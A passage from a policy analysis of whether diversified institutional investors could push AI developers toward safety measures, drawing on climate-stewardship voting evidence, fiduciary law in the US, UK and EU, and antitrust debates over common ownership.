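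A fund family counts as a universal owner in this study if it held more than 2,000 different stocks and sold less than 35% of its holdings over three years. Six families qualified: BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street, Charles Schwab, Northern Trust and Dimensional. Together they managed $5.75 trillion in 2016, or 43% of the money in American fund families.

The six backed 14% of environmental and social resolutions on average, compared with 30% for all families. Their size or the kind of funds they sell might explain that gap. The researchers therefore controlled for each family's assets, age, fees, turnover, volatility and number of stocks, and for its mix of equity, index and retail funds. These controls made the gap wider, because families with the six's other characteristics tended to support more resolutions than average:

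| Type of resolution | Average support, all families | Support expected from a family otherwise like the six | Average support from the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 30% | 37% | 17% |
| Social | 34% | 42% | 12% |
| Executive pay | 38% | 47% | 24% |

Part of the gap is a general habit of siding with management, since the six also gave less support to resolutions on ordinary governance and finance. But the gap was wider on environmental and social resolutions. After controlling separately for whether an investor was diversified and whether it was patient, the six were 16 percentage points less supportive of governance and finance resolutions, 22 points less supportive of environmental ones and 32 points less supportive of social ones. The overall result holds when any one of the six is left out, although they differed a lot. Vanguard backed 2% of climate resolutions, BlackRock 6%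 and Northern Trust 57%.

This is strong evidence that the biggest managers did not vote as the theory predicts, but it can't show that owning the whole market caused them to vote that way. The six families account for at most 24 of the roughly 700 yearly observations, and they may share something that the controls miss. Families also held different companies, so they voted on partly different resolutions. A manager might have opposed a badly written resolution while pressing the company in private.

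The share of a fund family's equity money in socially responsible funds did predict support for environmental and social resolutions. A share ten percentage points higher went with about six points more support. Managers may therefore have responded more to their clients' preferences than to their clients' holdings.

All six are asset managers, which Quigley does not count as universal owners. Asset owners seem to do better. *Blackrock vs Norway Fund at Shareholder Meetings* (Brière and colleagues, 2020) examined 35,382 resolutions from 2014. BlackRock and Norway's fund both opposed management more often on externalities than on financial questions, as the theory predicts, and their votes differed more on greenhouse gases. The researchers still give more weight to clients' values than to universal ownership as an explanation for the votes.

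CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, backed 86% of proposals for reports on cutting emissions in 2025, according to the Society for Corporate Governance (2026). CalPERS may not be typical. Sierra Club's *Most U.S. Public Pensions Underuse Proxy Voting to Manage Climate Risk* (2026) raised four pension funds' grades for climate voting and lowered four others'.

### Whether their ownership lowered emissions

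*The Big Three and corporate carbon emissions around the world* (Azar, Duro and colleagues, 2021) examined emissions instead of votes and found a more encouraging result. According to their 2020 working paper, they followed companies in 24 countries from 2005 to 2018 and compared each company's emissions with the share of it that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street had owned the year before.

When the three managers' combined stake in a company rose by 2.1 percentage points, a typical change, its emissions were about 2% lower. The link is up to three times as strong in some versions of the calculation. It appears only among large companies, only once the three own more than about 3% to 4%, and mainly in the last years of the study. If it held down to zero, their average stake of 4.8% would correspond to emissions about 5% lower than if they owned nothing, compared with the 40% cut that BlackRock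 forces in Condon's example.

Comparing a company with itself over time rules out fixed differences between companies, such as industry, but not other changes that happened at the same time, so Azar and colleagues added a test closer to an experiment. The Russell 1000 index contains the 1,000 largest American companies, and the Russell 2000 contains the next 2,000. A company just below the cutoff is one of the biggest in its index, so it attracts more index money than a nearly identical company just above it. Landing just below the cutoff raised the three managers' combined stake by almost one percentage point, and each extra point was associated with roughly 5% to 7% lower emissions.

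That makes it more likely that the managers had some influence. But the test covers only medium-sized American companies, and a change of index could affect a company in other ways. Azar and colleagues say that they have not shown causation. They also didn't test whether shareholders became richer or poorer, so the companies may have made emissions cuts that saved money anyway, such as using less energy. A company can also lower its own emissions by selling a power station that keeps running under a new owner.

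The two studies may both be right. The voting data stop in 2016, and BlackRock first named the environment as a priority for its company meetings in 2017. Managers can also influence a company without supporting a shareholder's resolution. In 2017 BlackRock voted against two Exxon directors because the company did not let its directors discuss climate strategy with shareholders, and Exxon then changed the policy.

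Four years later, Engine No. 1 put up four candidates for Exxon's board and won three seats with the big managers' votes. This is the clearest case of diversified investors overruling an oil company's management on an issue connected with climate change. But Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon had earned poor returns and was badly prepared for a fall in oil demand, and Exxon had lost $22 billion the year before. An investor who owned only Exxon shares could have voted the same way. The contest shows that index managers will remove directors when they think a company is failing its own shareholders, but not that they would do so to protect the rest of the portfolio.

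The effect on Exxon's business is also hard to judge, because nobody knows what the old board would have done. In 2023, with the new directors in place, Exxon agreed to buy the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion.

### What Climate Action 100+ achieved

Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors that presses the largest emitters to cut emissions, grew out of an analysis by CalPERS. In 2014 the fund promised to measure the emissions of its share portfolio, and it found that about 80 of the more than 10,000 companies it examined produced half the total. Other large investors owned the same companies, so CalPERS helped bring them together, and the coalition started in December 2017. Members divided the work, with CalPERS leading the talks at 22 companies.

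This looks like universal ownership in practice, and Condon treated it that way. In a 2021 reply, James Andrus and Anne Simpson, who ran CalPERS's governance programme, called her theory "a great after-the-fact explanation" that left out investors' actual motives. One such motive, they wrote, was the belief that companies would perform better if they adapted to a lower-carbon economy. By their account, CalPERS was often asking for things that it thought were good for the company itself.

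CalPERS had some reason to describe the motive this way, because an investor who admits to sacrificing one company for others risks legal trouble. Andrus and Simpson also accepted that universal owners have a proper interest in wider social problems. But if they described the motive correctly, we can learn little from the coalition's successes about whether investors would press an AI developer to accept a real loss.

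Climate Action 100+'s *Progress Update 2025* (2026) reports that 91% of the targeted companies had some board oversight of climate risk and 80% had a long-term target for cutting emissions. The coalition found much larger gaps in short-term targets and in matching spending to plans. One of its success stories is the Italian electricity company Enel, which published closing dates for its five remaining coal plants after investors asked for them. Enel restated its existing goal of leaving coal by 2027, so investors mainly gained a clearer timetable.

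These are the coalition's own figures, with no comparison group. Some of the companies would have set targets without it, because governments and customers were pressing them too. LSE reports a similar gap between long-term targets and current action in a wider group of more than 550 companies. The share whose targets fit 1.5°C of warming by 2050 rose from 9% in 2020 to 30% in 2025, but about three quarters were still off track for the next few years.

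### The managers leave

Vanguard never joined Climate Action 100+, and in late 2022 it left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, whose members had promised to work towards net-zero emissions by 2050. In March 2023, Republican attorneys general questioned most of the largest American managers about their membership of such groups. That June, Climate Action 100+, which had mainly asked companies for disclosure, began asking them to carry out their plans, and it asked some members to publish details of their talks. In December, a House committee subpoenaed BlackRock and State Street for documents about "collusive agreements", as S&P Global reported.

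In February 2024, the fund arms of JPMorgan and State Street left Climate Action 100+, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business. These changes removed nearly $14 trillion of assets from the group, according to Insurance Journal's *JPMorgan, State Street Quit Climate Group, BlackRock Steps Back* (2024). Climate Action 100+ (2024) confirmed that the bond manager PIMCO also left.

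None of the three biggest firms to step back blamed politics. State Street said the new demands threatened its independence, BlackRock raised legal concerns, and JPMorgan pointed to its own stewardship team. The political attacks and the tougher demands came in the same year, so the timing fits either explanation. It would be more worrying for universal owner theory if the demands were the main reason, because the managers would have stayed while the coalition asked mostly for information and stepped back once it asked for action.

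Some of their clients were angry. Brad Lander, who oversaw New York City's pension funds, accused the firms of "failing in their fiduciary duty" and said his office would consider their decisions when choosing managers (NYC Comptroller, 2024).

BlackRock left Net Zero Asset Managers in January 2025, and the group, which then had about 330 members, suspended its work soon afterwards. The group returned in February 2026 with just over 250 members, according to Manifest, and without BlackRock, Vanguard or State Street's main business, though ESG Dive lists State Street's European companies as members. It has dropped the 2050 goal from its commitment. Insurance Journal's *T. Rowe Among Signatories to Resurrected Net Zero Alliance* (2026) reports that the equivalent alliance for banks has lost almost all its North American members.

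Asset owners have mostly stayed in climate coalitions. Climate Action 100+ still has more than 600 members, down from over 700 in early 2024, and CalPERS leads the talks with 20 of the coalition's 164 target companies. In April 2026, the Net-Zero Asset Owner Alliance appointed new leaders from the United Nations staff pension fund and a French state investor (UNEP FI, 2026).

### Why a shared gain moves managers so little

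Index managers keep a very small share of any gain they bring about, even at fees above the 0.1% in the earlier examples. Brière and colleagues recorded average yearly fees of 0.12% at Vanguard, 0.18% at State Street and 0.30% at BlackRock, against 1.05% for the typical fund family. Suppose Vanguard's funds own 7% of every company and Vanguard secures the AI safety measure from the earlier examples, which brings companies a net $30 billion. Its customers gain $2.1 billion, and Vanguard collects about $2.5 million more a year in fees. It couldn't advertise a better return than a rival fund that follows the same index, because the rival would have gained just as much.

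Angering a client can easily cost more than that. If one state pension fund that pays the same fee takes $2.1 billion elsewhere, Vanguard loses everything it gained. A manager therefore has good reason to avoid any campaign that a large client might dislike, even one that would make its customers as a whole much richer. Clients like New York push in the other direction, but they have not brought the largest American managers back.

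Stewardship teams are also small compared with the number of companies they cover. In the periods that Azar and colleagues examined, BlackRock held calls or meetings with 1,458 companies (9% of those it owned), State Street with 686 (5%) and Vanguard, in half a year, with 356 (3%). Azar and colleagues point out that big active managers have even smaller teams, and that the three concentrate on large companies with high emissions. Small teams are therefore a better explanation for why managers neglect thousands of ordinary companies than for why they hold back from pressing large ones such as Exxon or Microsoft.

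Low fees don't fully explain the voting record either. Voting for a resolution somebody else wrote costs a manager almost nothing, yet Vanguard and BlackRock rarely did it. State Street charged less than BlackRock but backed 22% of environmental and social resolutions, compared with BlackRock's 3%. Business ties may explain some of this. Gerald Davis and Han Kim, cited by Brière and colleagues, found that large fund families with more corporate business, such as running companies' pension plans, sided with management more often across their whole portfolios.

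The law professor Fisch (2020), in *The Uncertain Stewardship Potential of Index Funds*, thinks that neither the structure nor the business of index funds suits them to demanding stewardship. Their purpose is to give ordinary people a cheap way to own the whole market, and asking them to pursue wider social goals could interfere with that. Higher spending on stewardship would presumably mean higher fees, and savers choose these funds largely because the fees are low.

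Fisch considers pass-through voting, in which a fund's investors decide how it votes. This could help a pension fund that holds its shares through BlackRock and wants to vote them for AI safety. It would help ordinary savers much less, because they have no more time than BlackRock does to study thousands of companies. A manager that hands over its votes may also have less influence in its meetings with executives.

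According to ECGI's summary of her March 2025 lecture, Condon still thinks investors have the incentive to act, but she now thinks no single investor takes responsibility for doing so. She also thinks antitrust lawsuits have discouraged them, even though the claims may fail.

### How AI differs from climate change

In one respect, AI developers are an easier target than the oil industry, because there are so few of them. About 80 companies accounted for half of the emissions in CalPERS's portfolio. Fewer than ten companies build the most capable American AI models or supply most of their computing power, so one well-staffed pension fund could meet all of those willing to talk.

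But partial success helps less with AI than with climate change. If half of the oil companies cut their emissions and the others don't make up for it, the world avoids a corresponding amount of warming. AI developers that investors fail to persuade may still cause a catastrophe even if the other half take more care, and several developers have founders who can ignore a shareholder vote.

A nearer disaster gives investors a stronger financial motive but less time to act, and they have been slow even when they succeeded. CalPERS promised to measure its emissions in 2014, and the coalition started more than three years later. After eight years of talks, the companies it has been talking to still fall short on near-term targets. Gan's main scenario allows 18 months for the takeoff, enough for one or two annual meetings at each company.

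Progress on preventing loss of control is also much harder to measure than progress on emissions. Azar and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.99 between five data providers' figures for the direct emissions that companies report, so an investor can see whether a company has kept its promise. No comparable measure exists for loss of control, so Gosling's test is harder to meet and companies can more easily make empty promises. Oil and power companies' first concessions included board committees and published policies, and an AI developer could offer both without changing how it trains or releases models.

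Politics is less clearly a disadvantage. Governments have agreed on a temperature goal, which gives climate investors a standard to hold companies to. But Clean Energy Wire's *Alliance of climate-ambitious countries needed as COP31 ends without deal* (2026) reports that this year's UN climate talks ended on November 22 without an overall agreement. In the United States, asking for lower emissions has become partisan. The White House Accord, by contrast, already commits six AI companies to outside audits. A manager who asked a developer to publish its audit results would be building on an accord that a Republican president signed, and should have less to fear from Republican officials than one who asked an oil company to pump less. Asking a developer to delay a model would probably provoke more opposition.

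Index managers' habit of siding with executives could also do less harm in AI than in oil, at least at companies whose executives want to be careful. Amodei and Altman have both called for a slower pace, while few oil executives have called for lower oil sales. An index manager that backed the board might protect a cautious developer from shareholders who wanted faster releases, but it would do nothing to restrain a reckless one.

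CalPERS has begun to consider AI in its shareholder voting. Its April 2026 guidelines address AI oversight, according to *Voting Guidelines* (2026), and let staff vote against directors at companies that abuse the process for excluding shareholder proposals. On climate change, the fund took about three years to go from measuring its own exposure to leading a coalition. It could move faster on AI because it already has the staff and allies and would have far fewer companies to press, but it would first have to decide what to measure.

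## Legal duties to one company, to one fund and to beneficiaries

A pension fund that wants an AI developer to take more care has to work through people who have their own legal duties. The developer's directors owe duties to the developer, an asset manager owes them to each of its clients, and pension trustees owe them to their members. Even if a safety measure would benefit a whole portfolio, the law could stop one of these people from pursuing it for that reason.

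### The case against Meta's directors

James McRitchie, a shareholder campaigner, sued Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta directors in Delaware, whose law governs Meta. Delaware directors owe duties to "the corporation and its stockholders". McRitchie argued that sensible stockholders diversify, so directors must run the company for people who own the whole market. Since a diversified portfolio rises and falls with the economy, directors would in effect have to do what was best for the economy.

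McRitchie's complaint drew on news reports that Meta had put user engagement ahead of teenagers' mental health and had done too little about human trafficking and vaccine misinformation. Zuckerberg owned about $67.6 billion of Meta's shares, and outside directors had to own at least $750,000 each. McRitchie said these holdings put their interests in conflict with those of diversified shareholders, so they should have to prove in court that their decisions were fair. He also suggested starting with companies big enough to affect the whole economy, which could have included the main AI developers.

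In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), the judge dismissed the claim before trial. He held that "its stockholders" means people in their role as owners of that one company. No Delaware court had said so explicitly, but he thought earlier decisions depended on that reading.

One of these was the 1986 Revlon case. Revlon, a cosmetics company, had given its shareholders notes, a form of debt, in exchange for some of their shares. Weeks later its directors favoured a takeover bidder who promised to support the price of the notes. Many noteholders probably still owned shares, so the promise would have helped those shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court still found the directors disloyal, because their duty was to get the best price for the shares. Laster reasoned that directors likewise could not run a company for the sake of its shareholders' other investments.

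He agreed that companies can profit by harming others and called this a serious concern, but thought regulation was a better remedy. If Delaware imposed a duty to the whole market, companies could incorporate in another state. He also cited a warning from Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock that such a duty could hurt customers, because an investor who owns rival companies gains when they all produce less and charge more.

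The ruling leaves directors considerable freedom. They may consider harm to society when it affects the company's long-term value, but they must not knowingly break the law, even if paying the fine would be cheaper than complying. A company can also write a duty to diversified investors into its charter, and Laster offered sample wording. However, changing an existing charter generally requires the board's support and a majority of the votes, so Zuckerberg could block such a change at Meta.

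The safety measure in the earlier example costs an AI developer $20 billion. If a catastrophe would destroy a developer worth $1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it listed, the measure pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least two percentage points. The diversified owner needed a cut of only 0.25 points. A measure that lowers the chance by one point is therefore good for the owner's portfolio but bad for the company.

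Directors might still be able to adopt the measure. Under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess directors who are informed, have no conflict of interest and honestly believe they are acting in the company's interest. Nobody knows how much a given measure lowers the risk, so a board that honestly estimated a two-point reduction would probably be protected even if the true figure was one. Directors don't have to adopt a safety measure because it would benefit shareholders' wider portfolios. They may adopt one they think is good for the company, but they take a legal risk if they admit that it isn't.

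The Court of Chancery is a trial court, and Delaware law doesn't cover every developer. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington and SpaceX in Texas. But Laster describes the focus on a single firm as the general American approach, so investors can expect similar arguments in other states.

### What changes at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic describes its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors could therefore adopt the one-point measure and say openly that it would cost shareholders money.

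This duty suits catastrophic risk better than a duty to diversified investors would, because it covers deaths and losses that don't affect the value of a portfolio. A universal owner can also invoke this duty by pointing out that a cyberattack would materially affect the banks and power companies it owns.

Anthropic's directors must weigh public safety, but shareholders can't easily enforce that duty or make them put safety first. Delaware law protects directors' informed, disinterested decisions unless no person of sound judgment would approve them. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the interests they must consider, and at a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A large pension fund could easily meet that test, but it would probably lose unless the directors had ignored safety almost completely.

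OpenAI's main business is also a public benefit corporation. Its October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California goes further by requiring directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security.

### What investors may ask of a board

Shareholders have more freedom than directors. Delaware's highest court has held that they may vote for personal profit or even on a whim, as long as they breach no duty to other shareholders. A fund may therefore vote for an AI safety proposal purely to protect its other holdings. Kahan and Rock (2023), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, accept this but doubt that such votes achieve much, because directors must still serve their own company.

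They imagine BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street openly carrying out Condon's plan by agreeing to elect new boards at Exxon and Chevron. Other shareholders could sue the directors for disloyalty, and a Delaware company can't excuse its directors from paying damages for that. Those shareholders could also sue the three managers, either as a group that controlled the company or for helping the directors breach their duties. Because the group would own more than 10% of the shares, it would probably have to hand back any profit from buying and selling them within six months. This would be very burdensome for index funds, which trade constantly.

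Managers can lower these risks by acting separately and giving reasons that concern only the company, but Kahan and Rock think each precaution also makes a campaign less effective. In 2021, for example, BlackRock backed a proposal that Exxon report on its climate lobbying and cited the risk to Exxon's reputation, though they suspect BlackRock also had its other holdings in mind. A reason like that can support a request for a report, but it is hard to use for Condon's plan, which would lower each company's share price by a fifth. Kahan and Rock found no campaign that had openly proposed such a sacrifice.

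Votes don't reveal much about motives either. In the contest between Exxon and Engine No. 1, four of Exxon's 30 largest shareholders are known to have backed management, and all four had a larger share of their portfolio in Exxon than the median shareholder in that group. This fits the idea that investors are more willing to let a company lose money when it makes up less of their portfolio. But one of the four was Norway's fund, which held Exxon in almost exactly the same proportion as the market.

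In a 2023 reply, also called *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon argues that companies already put diversified investors ahead of others. Large asset managers press companies in general to let shareholders elect the whole board every year, despite evidence that staggered elections suit some companies better. Diversified investors also press companies to pay out cash, which can hurt someone whose savings are all in one company.

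Gordon's legal argument starts with controlling shareholders. The oil company Sinclair wanted cash for projects elsewhere, so it made a subsidiary pay dividends so large that the subsidiary couldn't pursue new projects. In 1971 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed this because every shareholder received the same dividend per share. Gordon reasons that if a board may accommodate one powerful owner's outside interests, it may do the same for the diversified investors who own most of the shares.

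The comparison isn't perfect. Sinclair's minority shareholders received cash, but an employee who owned shares only in an AI developer would get nothing in return for a costly safety measure. Rules about board elections also differ from a deliberate loss at one company, because managers expect those rules to make companies more valuable on average.

Gordon is more convincing on Lehman Brothers. Lehman's shareholders could lose only what they had invested, but its collapse did far more damage to the rest of the market. He questions the idea that shareholders should have had no legitimate role in making such a bank take less risk. He also notes that a board may act early against a disaster that would ruin its own company as well as others. Both points apply to an AI developer that could cause a catastrophe by itself.

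After the Meta ruling, Gordon wrote in *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that the court was right not to force directors to serve diversified investors. But he thinks directors may choose to consider those investors' interests, and that shareholders who disagree can vote the directors out.

The two sides disagree less in practice than in theory. Kahan and Rock think that directors face little legal risk if they can give a plausible reason based on the company's own future. An investor who asks for outside testing could cite lawsuits, customer trust and the likelihood of stricter regulation, and the board could agree to the request under either view of the law. The dispute matters more when an investor asks for a long delay that would clearly reduce the developer's value.

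### When one manager's funds disagree

Tallarita's simulation of an emissions cut showed that one manager can run funds with opposed interests. Suppose a manager runs a whole-market fund and a technology fund, and the safety measure again costs the developer $20 billion and saves other companies $50 billion.

| Fund | Share of developer | Share of other firms | Loss | Gain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
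| Whole-market fund | 4% | 4% | $800m | $2bn | +$1.2bn |
| Technology fund | 1% | 0.1% | $200m | $50m | −$150m |
| Both together | 5% | 4.1% | $1bn | $2.05bn | +$1.05bn |

The manager's clients would gain more than $1 billion in total if the measure passed. But if the manager voted the technology fund's shares for it on that basis, that fund's investors would lose $150 million to benefit other people. Kahan and Rock think this would breach the duty the manager owes to each client separately. By the same reasoning, the manager may not vote the whole-market fund's shares against the measure to protect the technology fund.

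The manager can instead vote 4% of the developer's shares for the measure and 1% against, which reduces its net support from 5% of the shares to 3%. The SEC told managers in 2019 to consider whether a single voting policy was in the best interest of every client. Kahan and Rock say that managers often leave such decisions to the individual funds.

The technology fund should support a safety measure that protects its own holdings by more than the measure costs. Some measures could meet that test, because a severe catastrophe would probably hit technology companies along with everyone else. The fund's manager has to judge this for the fund alone.

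Managers also have a commercial reason to keep the funds separate. Exxon and Chevron made up about 39% of BlackRock's American energy fund, so a 20% fall in both would have cost its investors nearly 8%. Kahan and Rock expect such investors to move to a rival that promises to put them first. A manager that sacrificed its technology fund's returns for the benefit of its other funds would risk losing investors in the same way.

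Taking different positions for different funds is harder in private meetings, where one stewardship team often speaks for many funds. The team could say that only the whole-market fund wants the measure, but the developer would then know that the manager's clients disagreed.

A manager may press for AI safety on behalf of a fund whose portfolio as a whole gains from it, but not at the expense of a fund that loses. Some pension funds face the same limit, because they manage separate pools of money for different groups of members. Kahan and Rock suggest that managers may even have a duty to consider a diversified client's whole portfolio when they vote on advisory proposals.

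### American pension trustees

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) covers private employers' retirement plans. Its duty of prudence requires trustees and others who control a plan to use the care and skill of a knowledgeable person in the same position. Its duty of loyalty requires them to act solely in the members' interest and for the purpose of providing benefits. Both duties apply to shareholder votes, which the Department of Labor has long regarded as plan assets, according to Mayer Brown's *DOL Issues New Guidance Targeting Retirement Plan Proxy Voting*.

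The Supreme Court held in 2014 that the "benefits" an ERISA trustee must aim to provide are financial, so the trustee can't count the wages members might lose to AI or the value they place on staying alive.

A trustee's motives also matter. Kahan and Rock quote legal scholars who say that, under the strict form of the duty of loyalty, acting from mixed motives is itself wrongdoing. A trustee who backs a safety measure to protect both the plan and humanity could be in more legal danger than one who thinks only about the plan.

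In *Spence v. American Airlines*, a member of the airline's retirement plans sued over how BlackRock had voted the shares in the plans' index funds. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas found that American had breached its duty of loyalty by allowing, or failing to monitor, BlackRock's "ESG [environmental, social and governance] activism" in votes and company meetings, as October Three's *Texas district court orders remedies in American Airlines ESG/proxy voting litigation* explains.

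The judge found no breach of prudence because American had followed the usual practice in its industry when it chose and kept BlackRock, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Spence v. American Airlines* (2026). So an employer could follow common practice and still breach its duty of loyalty. The members received no money in the final judgment that September because they had not proved that the breach caused any loss. But the judge permanently ordered American to keep non-financial aims out of the plans' management and voting, as Ropes & Gray's *Final Judgment in Spence v. American Airlines* (2025) reports.

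Spence doesn't forbid a trustee from acting on AI risk for financial reasons. A trustee who concludes that a catastrophe would reduce members' savings has a financial aim, even if the measure costs one company money. But the case shows that a judge might reject a manager's claim that its aims are financial, and that the employer may be held responsible for the manager's conduct. Spence is a trial judge's decision, so other courts don't have to follow it.

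A federal Labor Department rule in effect since January 2023 lets plans consider some ESG factors, according to Ballotpedia's *Prudence and Loyalty in Selecting Plan Investments and Exercising Shareholder Rights rule*. The department sent a proposed replacement to the White House on June 30, 2026. Ballotpedia's *Labor Department submits revised ESG rule to White House* (2026) reports that it would stop trustees from prioritising such factors when they choose investments or use shareholder rights. PLANSPONSOR's *DOL’s Replacement ESG Rule Reaches White House* describes it as a ban on weighing climate and social factors. Such a rule might still allow a purely financial case for AI safety, but cautious trustees could decide that an AI vote wasn't worth the trouble.

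Members can't always sue, because the Supreme Court in *Thole v. U.S. Bank* required them to show a concrete injury of their own, which is difficult when an employer has promised them a fixed pension. *The Legal Limits of ESG in Fiduciary Decision-Making* (2026, CLS Blue Sky Blog) reports that a New York court dismissed, on similar grounds, a challenge to the city pension funds' decision to sell certain investments. This requirement protects both trustees who press for AI safety and those who do nothing.

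ERISA doesn't cover state and city funds such as CalPERS, whose duties come mainly from state law and differ from place to place. Nothing clearly requires trustees of private plans to press AI developers on safety. They may do so to protect the plan's investments, but not for the sake of members' lives or jobs.

### Britain and the European Union

British law also requires trustees to put members' financial interests first, but it recognises a broader range of factors that may affect those interests. The Law Commission, which advises on the law of England and Wales, concluded in 2014 that trustees should take account of anything financially material to their investments, however it is classified. Since 2019, most workplace schemes have had to state how they consider such matters, including environmental and social ones, over a period suited to their members. Under the voluntary Stewardship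 Code, investors have been asked since 2020 to respond to "market-wide and systemic risks". Railpen can therefore call AI a risk to the whole system while acting within its ordinary duties.

British trustees may also act on a non-financial concern if they have good reason to think that members share it and if acting on it does not risk significant financial harm to the fund. Trustees could probably support an outside test of each new model on this ground alone if it would cost the portfolio 0.01%, but they would need a financial case to support a five-year halt to AI development.

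European Union law requires workplace pension funds to invest in the best long-term interests of their members as a whole. Under a 2016 directive, member states must let these funds consider the long-term effect of their investments on environmental, social and governance factors. A fund may therefore consider the harm its companies do to others, as well as outside threats to those companies. The directive doesn't mention AI, and this permission doesn't oblige funds to prevent the harm they consider.

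British courts have been reluctant to turn such permission into a duty. In 2023 the Court of Appeal refused to let two members of the main university pension scheme sue its directors for having no plan to sell fossil fuel investments. A member who wanted to force a fund to press AI developers would probably find it even harder, because the evidence for catastrophic AI risk is much weaker than the evidence on climate change.

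### The evidence a trustee would need

Suppose a proposed testing rule for an AI developer would cost a $10 billion plan 0.1% of its assets, or $10 million. If a particular kind of cyberattack would cost the plan's other holdings $1 billion, a trustee who votes for the rule needs grounds to believe that it would make such an attack at least one percentage point less likely. The plan's votes are unlikely to decide the outcome, but this reduces the expected cost and the expected benefit by the same proportion, so the comparison doesn't change. The plan's small influence matters only when the trustee decides how much to spend on a campaign.

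Underwriters' scenarios could provide an estimate of the loss, and independent technical advisers could judge whether the rule would work. A court would give more weight to a record made before the vote than to a justification written after a lawsuit began. After Spence, an American trustee should also check how its asset manager votes and what reasons it gives.

The same file would be useful in Britain, where trustees could add a survey showing that members want the fund to press AI developers. But an ERISA trustee who relied on such a survey would give an opposing lawyer evidence of a non-financial motive.

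## Antitrust objections to investors acting together

A single pension fund rarely has enough votes to change how an AI developer behaves, so trustees who can justify a safety demand will usually want allies. Acting together raises a problem under antitrust law, which protects competition. An investor with stakes in every developer gains little when one overtakes another or undercuts its prices. It may therefore want a slower race, but customers pay more if shared ownership makes developers compete less.

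### How shared owners can soften competition

Suppose an airline could earn an extra $10 million by cutting fares, mostly from passengers it took from a rival, which would lose $12 million. Someone who owns only the first airline wants the cut. An investor with 5% of both would gain $500,000 on the first and lose $600,000 on the second, so it would prefer fares to stay high. It doesn't have to tell anyone this, because it can let executives' pay depend less on beating rivals. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer and colleagues, 2023) found that executives' wealth is less sensitive to their own company's performance where common ownership is higher.

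Economists often measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. Two companies with half the market each score 50² + 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. A modified version of this index adds a second sum for shared ownership:

modified index = Σ sⱼ² + Σ (sⱼ × sₖ × λⱼₖ)

Here sⱼ is company j's market share, and λⱼₖ is the weight that company j puts on company k's profits, as in the model of the AI race. The second sum includes each pair of different companies twice, once in each direction.

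If one investor owns half of each company and each has a different founder who owns the rest, λ is 0.5, as before. With two companies, shared ownership adds 2 × 50 × 50 × 0.5 = 2,500 points, bringing the index to 7,500. If the investor owned both companies outright, λ would be 1 and the index would be 10,000, the same as for a monopoly.

The index can exaggerate the effect of small stakes. Suppose the investor owns only 5% of each company, and the rest of each company belongs to its own set of 9,500 small shareholders, who own 0.01% each. Then λ is 0.96 and the index is about 9,800, even though the owners of 95% of the shares want the companies to compete. The formula gives scattered shareholders almost no influence. That may be reasonable for a close vote, but it is a strong assumption about how executives set prices.

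### The dispute over air fares

José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested the idea on US domestic flights from 2001 to 2014 in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). Airlines face different rivals on different routes, so a change in who owns them raises the modified index more on some routes than on others. The researchers compared each airline's average fares on the same route at different times. They estimated that common ownership raised fares by about 3% to 7%. Common ownership also added about ten times as many points to the index as the increase that regulators then presumed likely to give merging companies more power over prices.

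They then looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival asset manager, Barclays Global Investors, which combined two sets of airline shares for reasons that had little to do with airlines. Fares rose more on the routes where the purchase increased common ownership more.

Critics object that the modified index contains market shares, which change with fares and demand as well as with ownership. In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) re-examined the data and found that the link with fares came from the market shares in the index, not from who owned or controlled the airlines. The result also depended on how much control one assumes shareholders keep over a bankrupt airline, and several large airlines went bankrupt in those years. In *Does Common Ownership Really Increase Firm Coordination?*,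 Katharina Lewellen and Michelle Lowry (2021) criticised tests based on mergers between investors. The 2009 purchase followed the financial crisis, which hit some companies harder than others, and this difference could be mistaken for an effect of ownership.

Evidence from other industries is also mixed. In *Common Ownership in America*, Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson (2021) calculated how much weight large American companies would put on one another's profits if executives tried to maximize the value of their shareholders' portfolios. The average rose from about 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. But when they studied breakfast cereal, they found that a model of ordinary competition fitted prices better than one in which companies took account of their shareholders' other holdings.

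Hopes that common ownership will slow the AI race and fears that it will raise prices both depend on λ, the weight executives give to their shareholders' other investments. If executives ignore those investments, as the cereal study suggests, common ownership does little harm to customers but also won't slow the race by itself. Investors would have to press developers for safety deliberately, which is more likely to break the law than passively owning shares.

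A universal owner also has less reason to want high prices than an investor who owns companies in only one industry. Suppose AI developers raise prices and collect an extra $10 billion, $8 billion from other companies and $2 billion from households. An investor with 5% of every company gains $500 million on the developers but loses $400 million on their customers. A fund that owned 5% of the developers and nothing else would keep the full $500 million. In *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar and Xavier Vives (2021) found a similar pattern in airlines, where common ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street was associated with lower fares and common ownership by other investors with higher ones.

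### A proposal to limit holdings

In response to the airline evidence, Eric Posner, Fiona Scott Morton and Glen Weyl proposed a new rule in *A Proposal to Limit the Anti-Competitive Power of Institutional Investors* (2017). In an industry dominated by a few companies, an investor with shares in more than one of them could own no more than 1% of the industry. An investor who wanted a larger stake would have to choose a single company. Index funds could still hold the whole market if they stayed completely passive, meaning they couldn't discuss business with executives or use their votes to influence the outcome.

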